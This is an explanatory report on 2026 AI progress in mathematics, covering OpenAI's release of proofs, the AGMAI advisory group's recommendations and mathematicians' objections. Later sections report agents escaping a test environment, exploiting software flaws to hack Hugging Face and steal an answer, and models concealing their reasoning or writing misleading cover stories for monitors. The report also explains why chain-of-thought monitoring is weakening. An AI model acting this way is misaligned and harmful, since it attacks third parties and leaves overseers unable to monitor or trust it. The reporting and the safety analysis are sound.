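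By November, many people who follow AI closely had shortened their timelines. Mowshowitz wrote that METR's report had led many readers to do so. He thought progress was several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario for rapid self-improvement, and that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He added that the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

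Two founders of Google DeepMind also gave forecasts. Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (2026), and said "I'm updating nearer and nearer." On November 25, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is probably a higher bar than Legg's, so the two forecasts may be closer than they look. Anthropic had proved the Riemann hypothesis and METR had published its estimate by the time Legg spoke, so his figure is weak evidence of the effect of OpenAI's model in particular.

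Other researchers were more cautious, though most gave no dates. Owen and Bye concluded in October that AI was "far from automating AI R&D", but noted that recent models scored far better than models would have a year earlier. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join UC Berkeley, said he was not surprised that models fell short on METR's open-ended tasks. Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own job in February, and the models failed every task. He predicted at the time that this would change by the end of the decade.

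Experts disagree even about mathematics, where the evidence for rapid progress is clearest. Aaronson wrote on November 25 that "for the first time ever" he felt a proof that P ≠ NP was not far off. Such a proof would settle the most famous question in computer science, which is whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Fortnow, who has followed the same results as closely, sees no good approach to it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), published in December, he stood by his old prediction that "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

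## How have publication, safety and release been handled?

By September 21, OpenAI had solutions to more than 100 open problems, but it was on bad terms with many of the people who would have to read them. On the day it announced these results, nine mathematicians introduced their advisory group, AGMAI. The group published its advice, so anyone can compare it with what OpenAI released on October 6.

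### How AGMAI came about

Earlier in September, 25 Fields Medal winners had signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They complained that AI labs often rushed to announce solutions before anyone had written them up properly, separated out the new ideas or cited earlier work, according to InternetUA's *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється* (2026), roughly "OpenAI's feud with mathematicians escalates". They also argued that an AI's ideas never fully come alive unless mathematicians develop them and pass them on to one another. By September 22, nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter, according to Hairer's *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026).

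OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead, and invited others to join, according to the group's website. The nine members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Gowers, Hairer and Witten have Fields Medals.

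No company pays the members. The Institute for Advanced Study gives them technical, legal and communications help. Hairer says they signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from the obvious confidentiality requirements. They offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics.

AGMAI has no decision-making power at OpenAI or any other company, so it can't make them take its advice. Hairer expected AI labs to put their own spin on whatever the group said, and thought they might ignore it. He joined anyway, partly because mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain afterward, and partly because a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites".

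In a comment on Hairer's post, Jerome Buzzi wrote that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had had the slightest interest in doing so. His point about motives is fair, but hired advisers would have worked for OpenAI, probably in private, whereas outsiders can hold the company to AGMAI's recommendations.

### What AGMAI asked for and what OpenAI published

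AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. On September 29 it published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), whose recommendations had the support of "a clear plurality of respondents", meaning the largest group but possibly less than half.

The group first asked labs to stop trying advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists can't use. The rest of its advice was for labs that continue anyway. OpenAI disagreed with its advisers about stopping and continued testing. In its October 6 announcement, it wrote that it was important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics and other sciences so that it could develop tools for those fields faster.

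AGMAI then recommended that a mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it should post a preprint, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. It made five technical recommendations for papers that nobody understands, which included almost all of the October manuscripts.

**1. Citations and writing.** The lab should search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if its model found them independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepted that current models might not write as well as mathematicians, but said a lab should still do its best.

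OpenAI seems to have fallen well short on citations and exposition, as Dana Moshkovitz's complaints about the Unique Games paper suggest, and it promised to improve them only in future releases. It had just a week between the public recommendations and the release, though it had been consulting AGMAI before then. A model could have rewritten 722 manuscripts quickly, but checking the results for new mistakes would have taken longer.

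**2. An independent repository.** AGMAI wanted labs to deposit results in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls. It wanted the repository to give each paper a permanent identifier that others can cite, record every later change and ideally allow comments. OpenAI used its own account on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and added rules for revising and citing papers. GitHub keeps a history of changes, which proved useful for the next day's withdrawals and repairs, but an account's owner can still delete or replace its contents. OpenAI said it was looking into community-hosted alternatives that would meet AGMAI's guidelines, so it apparently accepted that GitHub did not.

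The same recommendation included a request that labs not use mathematical results to market their models. OpenAI probably could not have fully complied, because any large set of proofs from an unreleased model advertises that model, even if the announcement is modest.

**3. How each result came about.** AGMAI asked for five pieces of information about every result:

| Requested for each result | What OpenAI published |
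|---|---|
| Name of the model | "Internal frontier model", with a link to the Navier–Stokes page |
| Prompts | Ten, according to Leech and colleagues |
| Summary of the reasoning | Ten |
| Time taken | Computing as equivalent hours of ChatGPT Pro, about three on average |
| Estimated cost | No amount in dollars in the announcement |

It is unclear whether OpenAI published any of the prompts. Its announcement mentions the ten summaries of the model's reasoning but no prompts, while Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI had published prompts for ten proofs. Both can be true, because OpenAI introduced its list of additional details with "these include", so the list may be incomplete. Even if Leech and colleagues are right, more than 97% of the result families came without a prompt. This is a serious gap because a prompt can be anything from the bare statement of a problem to a detailed plan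 for solving it, and a reader who hasn't seen it can't tell how much a person contributed.

AGMAI also encouraged labs to publish the model's first, uncleaned version of each proof, which would help historians and skeptics alike.

**4. Formal proofs.** Labs should put proofs into Lean as far as possible and include a separate file that states the theorem, so that a program can check that the proof establishes exactly that. If this would delay publication too much, they should say clearly how far the formal version has got. OpenAI came reasonably close to meeting this standard. It provided complete certificates for 42% of the results in the first days and promised more.

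**5. Failures.** A lab that releases many results at once should explain how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 attempted problems only partly meets this request, because it doesn't show how many of the failures were about as hard as the successes. OpenAI also didn't explain in the announcement how it chose the problems.

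The rest of AGMAI's advice was about money and access. It argued that a lab that publishes mathematics nobody understands should help pay for people to understand it, and should give more support for more important and complex results. It also said existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money, so that labs don't direct research into their own proofs. OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on major AI results, but did not say in the announcement how much it would spend or who would choose the recipients.

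Capucci (2026), posting on a Mastodon server for mathematicians, summarized the group's view that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. OpenAI said it was working to release the model responsibly but gave no date.

OpenAI followed part of nearly every recommendation except the first, which was to stop. It complied most where doing so also made its results more credible, as with Lean proofs and the number of attempts, and less where complying would have meant slow editorial work or giving up control.

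### Objections to the October release

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which mathematicians founded in September, rejected the release entirely. Its members publicly commit not to work for AI companies or publish text written by AI models. They can also commit to avoiding AI in their core mathematical work, according to AHM's *The Association for Human Mathematics* (2026).

The day after the release, AHM (2026) wrote that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". It accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central request. It called publishing more than 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

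The accusation about AGMAI is half right. OpenAI said it had drawn on the group's advice but did not mention that the group opposed the testing that produced the results. However, the group did not object to publication. Many of the results already existed by September 29, and for those AGMAI's first principle was that labs should release significant results responsibly and "as soon as possible". If OpenAI had kept its proofs secret, other mathematicians could have spent months on problems it had already solved.

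AHM also rejected the idea that the release advances mathematics. AHM measures progress by the growth of human understanding, and on October 7 almost nobody understood the new proofs. The objection would be hard to defend if mathematics were a collection of true theorems, because the zeta theorem is new, important and checked in Lean. Number theorists soon worked through its proof, so for that result at least the objection lost much of its force. It may hold for longer for papers that few specialists want to read.

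A more practical worry is secrecy. InternetUA pointed out that a lab that spots other researchers' promising route to a discovery can now spend tens of millions of dollars to get there first. That gives mathematicians a reason to hide unfinished work, or at least to keep it out of AI tools, and the dispute over Buckmaster's Codex sessions gave them another. Such secrecy would be a loss, since the August 28 model's Navier–Stokes proof continued a strategy that two mathematicians had published. InternetUA's article also reported that OpenAI had withdrawn its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech after criticism from researchers there.

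OpenAI said it wanted the results to lead to further discoveries, and it presented the reasoning summaries and attempt counts as a matter of scientific openness. In September it had also written of preparing the field for rapid progress. That is a persuasive reason to announce and publish the results, since doctoral students choosing a topic that autumn needed to know what an AI could already do. But it doesn't explain why so many results had to appear on one day.

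### Isolation, and what it can't do

OpenAI had a recent reason to keep the Navier–Stokes agents on isolated machines. Over the summer, a swarm of its agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused some training in response, and then tightened security further after early evidence that Astra was good at hacking. Astra became the first model OpenAI rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk under its own rules.

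The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn gave more detail in *RSI真的来了！* (roughly, "RSI is really here!"). It reported that an unreleased model trying to solve a test problem used a series of previously unknown software flaws to escape, gained administrator rights at Hugging Face, and took the answer from a database there. It also reported that the agents obeyed a rule against manipulating people but broke nearly every other rule in their way.

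A stored copy of the internet is a sensible answer to this because it lets agents read the mathematical literature without giving them access to anyone else's servers, provided the isolation works. But it doesn't reveal what the agents are trying to do, and they write too much for people to find out by reading everything. They produced about 300 billion tokens that week, or roughly 225 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to read it all. Thorough monitoring of a run this size has to rely on other AI models, and on the agents' written reasoning being a reasonable guide to what they are doing.

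### Pachocki's warning

On September 6, two days before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes proof, its chief scientist published *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay about the weakness of that guide. In it, he recalled a night in mid-2023 when results from a project named "RLSlow" first convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models. He and a colleague stayed at the office, trying to absorb the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetime.

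He argues that developers grow modern AI more than they design it, so they can't assume that it shares human principles. In Wallstreetcn's summary, he describes two ways of teaching a model good values. Developers can reward good behavior during reinforcement learning, but the lesson may not carry over to situations that the training didn't cover. They can also rely on the idea of goodness that a model picks up from human writing in pretraining, but if they push a generally well-meaning model hard enough to solve difficult problems, it may learn to rationalize whatever gets results.

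Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI has depended on reading the model's chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The idea was that if developers reward only the final result and never the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. According to Kahn, this approach is becoming less reliable because advanced models such as Astra can manipulate their own chain of thought and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing one. "Our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing," Pachocki wrote. He expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress in general.

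Two months later, OpenAI published a study of the problem, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). A team that included Pachocki measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write. Models that predicted text more accurately after pretraining were better at silent reasoning, and some changes to the architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, could increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The team called these imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but concluded that together they suggest models become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

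The August 28 model's abilities most plausibly come from more reinforcement learning, a better pretrained base and perhaps a new architecture, all of which OpenAI's study linked to weaker monitoring. OpenAI hasn't published monitoring measurements for this model, so it may be an exception, but there is no obvious reason to expect that.

It also makes the ten reasoning summaries from October weaker evidence of how the model found a proof than they would have been a few years ago, because they condense text that the model may be able to shape. It doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct.

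### Slow down, or keep going?

Pachocki concluded that safety has to set the pace. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted the labs' own safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. In a blog post about the essay, Mowshowitz (2026) took him to mean that OpenAI would hold back further scaling unilaterally if necessary, but could not solve the problem alone.

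But he also thought that the best reason to keep making models much smarter at speed was "the need to build defensive systems". If other people will soon have AI that can break into almost any computer, defenders need AI that can find and repair the weaknesses first. He also hoped that automated research would help with alignment.

Kahn, writing in Fortune, called this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI, and noted that it fits poorly with a call to slow down. The two positions are compatible in principle, since a lab could train at a moderate speed and give its best models to defenders first. But the argument works only if the lab can trust the defensive model, which might be another attacker if nobody can monitor it, and Pachocki's main point is that the best tool for establishing that trust is getting worse. The need for a smarter defense would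 also be much less urgent if rivals slowed down too, which is presumably why Pachocki puts so much weight on international coordination.

According to Wallstreetcn's summary, OpenAI believed that a little more computing power would give its models another leap at the mathematical frontier, but chose to hold back and save the computing power for automated alignment research. If the summary is accurate, holding back may have meant not training a model especially for mathematics, since OpenAI kept working on open problems. It had just made its huge attempt on Navier–Stokes and went on to publish hundreds of other results.

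### Has OpenAI released the model?

OpenAI had probably not released the model as of early December. On November 24, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) still described the model behind the hundreds of mathematical results as unreleased.

That makes it unlikely that the August 28 model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI had already tested by then. Neither OpenAI's October announcement nor Mills's article in Axios connects the two, and there is no good evidence elsewhere that they are the same model. The name is also weak evidence against it, since "6.2" suggests an update to Astra, while OpenAI had called the August 28 model "next-generation". A looser relationship is quite possible. For example, OpenAI could have trained GPT-6.2 Astra partly on the August 28 model's solutions, or built both on the same base.

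Mills's report suggests why a release might take a long time. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told her that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control. Some had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them, the failure Pachocki had warned about. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profits first.

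These accounts are anonymous, and Mills did not say that the August 28 model was among those that had alarmed staff. She mentioned its mathematics as public evidence of how powerful unreleased models had become. OpenAI told her only that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since an unreleased model carried it out.

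Some people in this debate want the companies to keep their most capable models to themselves and offer outsiders products for particular fields, including science and mathematics. That would be an uncomfortable compromise for mathematicians, who might get useful tools but not access to the strongest model. If OpenAI kept trying that model on open problems, it would make permanent the practice that AGMAI asked it to stop.
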